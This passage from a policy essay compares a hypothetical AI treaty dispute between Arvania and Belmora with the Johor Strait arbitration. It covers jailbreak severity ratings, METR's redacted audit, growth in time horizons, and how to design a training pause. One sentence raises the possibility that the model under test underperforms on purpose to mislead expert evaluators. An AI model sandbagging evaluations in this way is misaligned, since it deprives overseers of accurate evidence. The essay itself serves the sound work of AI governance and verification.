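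When recommending remedies, the experts could borrow from the scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting to rate the severity of jailbreaks. The ratings depend on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs and how easily someone could discover it. A model whose jailbreaks rated as low severity on all four criteria might need only better safeguards. But safeguards against outside users would not help if the agreement was meant to stop AI from doing AI research inside Arvania's own laboratories.

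The ban on releasing weights has a similar weakness. It is worth having, because anyone who downloads a model can keep using it whatever a court later orders. But a developer that makes its money by selling access to a private model had no plans to publish the weights anyway. Singapore gave up little by its promise about the revetment for the same reason. Neither restriction covers the activity that changes the situation day by day, which was infilling at Area D and in Arvania would be further training and the use of the model to develop its successor.

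Cotra's arithmetic suggests how much the second of these could matter. Progress in AI depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so she estimates that doubling the overall pace means finding better methods two to three times as fast. Finding them requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress on methods grows with the square root of each:

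pace of discovery = √(research work × experimental computing power)

With computing power unchanged, finding methods at two to three times the pace then takes four to nine times as much research work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. These numbers are rough, and the equal weighting of computing power and research work is only an assumption. But if the numbers are anywhere near right, a model used only by its developer could still be the main cause of the next model.

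### Secrets on both sides

Malaysia and Singapore had to share data about currents and mud, whereas Arvania would have to let experts chosen by a rival examine one of its most valuable technologies.

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the nearest existing example. According to METR, the company offered unprecedented access, including data on training, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. In the published report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove details that could "accelerate other AI developers". Belmora might be the kind of developer Anthropic had in mind. Even with this access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

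Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted Congress to demand the full report. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace of progress. They object that outsiders must take METR's conclusions on trust.

The Johor method of choosing experts offers a partial answer. Belmora's government would not need to see the evidence if two experts it had chosen saw all of it and signed the conclusion. The published report could then give success rates and leave out how the model works. Arvania would still worry that the two experts might go home and describe what they had seen. It could reduce the risk by insisting on experts from third countries and letting them run tests without inspecting the weights or the training methods. But if the experts suspected the model of underperforming on purpose, they would have to ask for that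 deeper access.

Belmora also has secrets to protect, because Arvania could train the model to pass or fail any tests Belmora handed over. If the tests came from Belmora's intelligence agencies, like the classified American test, Belmora might refuse to let anyone else see them. Arvania could then fairly object that it was being judged on evidence it could not check, much as Anthropic did in June. The experts would need tests that both sides accept but Arvania's developers have not seen. At Johor, DHI similarly produced new measurements that belonged to neither government.

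### A model that can be copied

AI is more dangerous to leave unregulated because it can be copied, and no court can retrieve a model once copies have spread. Copying also makes AI easier to study. The experts can save a copy of the model on the first day and test it as often as they like, which the Johor engineers could not do with the original strait.

If Arvania keeps training, however, testing a saved copy settles the question only if the copy passes the 40-hour line, since its successor almost certainly passes it too. If the copy falls short, the experts know very little about the model Arvania has by the time they report, especially if the copy is old.

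Undoing the work would also be different. Digging the sand out of Area D would have been expensive for Singapore, but others could have confirmed the removal by boat or satellite. Arvania could delete a model in minutes at no cost, but Belmora could hardly ever be sure that no copy remained, and Arvania's researchers would still remember how they had made it.

### Thirteen months at the current pace

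Time is the largest difference. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow about twelvefold (2^(13 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 12) during a 13-month study like Johor's.

| Period | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The June 2026 withdrawal | 19 days | 1.1 times |
| Appointing the Johor experts | 85–115 days | 1.7–2.1 times |
| Johor order to delivery of the interim report | 352 days | 9 times |
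| Johor order to final report | 13 months | 12 times |

The result is fairly sensitive to the doubling time. If that is 10 per cent shorter or longer, about the most that ErnestScribbler's reanalysis would allow, the horizon becomes 10 to 16 times as long over 13 months. The trend could also slow down or speed up. A horizon twelve times as long does not make a model twelve times as dangerous. If Naam is right, progress on real work inside companies is much slower than on METR's tasks.

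Even so, if Arvania's models improve at the pace of METR's trend, Arvania and Belmora disagree by only about seven months of training. By Belmora's measurement, the model passed 40 hours about two months ago, and by Arvania's, it will do so in about five months. A 13-month study would therefore report nearly eight months after Arvania's models had passed 40 hours by Arvania's own tests.

In that case, a slow study without a pause would be worse than useless to Belmora, because Arvania could cooperate fully, keep every promise and still pass the agreed limit long before the experts finished. The Johor Strait, by contrast, was still recognisably the same when the experts described it in November 2004 as when the two governments had argued about it in Hamburg.

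### Pausing the training or letting it continue

The case for a full pause starts from those numbers. It is also stronger than the case for stopping work at Area D, because a paused training run does no damage, unlike the sheet piles at Tekong. Arvania can store the model, use the computers for other work, and later resume from the same point. Some people in the industry want more time anyway. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown.

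Arvania would reply that Belmora could stop its strongest competitor simply by making an accusation. Evidence would be easy to find, since a motivated evaluator can choose the tasks, the reliability level and the method of estimating human times. A 13-month pause would leave Arvania about 3.6 doublings behind any country outside the agreement, with no obvious way to recover the loss if the experts cleared the model.

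There is also a safety argument for continuing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) argues that automated research could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and build defences against dangerous AI. A long halt would delay that work too. But the paper adds that these benefits do not necessarily mean the world should pursue rapid self-improvement, and that any decision to proceed must depend on preserving human control. The argument is therefore a good reason to exempt some safety research from a pause, but a much weaker reason to train a more capable model while experts are checking whether the current one is over the limit.

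The risk of false accusations is more serious, but the agreement could discourage them. It could require Belmora to submit its test results in writing, stop its own comparable training for as long as Arvania's is stopped, and compensate Arvania if the complaint proves baseless. Judge Lucky suggested a similar promise of compensation in 2003. A mutual pause would prevent Belmora from catching up while Arvania's training is stopped, but it would not prevent countries outside the agreement from doing so. The length of the pause therefore matters a great deal.

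A short pause tied to the early report seems the best compromise. Arvania would stop training the disputed model, and stop using it to develop a successor, for the 30 days the experts need to give a provisional opinion. At the current pace, horizons grow by about a fifth in that time, and a leading developer could probably survive losing that much progress. If the experts found a reasonable possibility that the model had crossed the line, the pause would continue until their final report, for at most another 60 days. Otherwise it would end automatically, and Arvania could resume training but would have to give the experts a newly saved copy of the model every few weeks, so that their final report did not describe an obsolete version.

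Thirty days is very little time for four experts who may distrust each other's governments. The June dispute ended faster, but it concerned a single jailbreak, and the developer badly wanted its product back on sale. Here, Belmora might prefer delay while the pause lasted, and Arvania might prefer it once the pause had ended. The governments would therefore have to choose the experts, prepare the tests and agree on access to the data centres before any dispute began.
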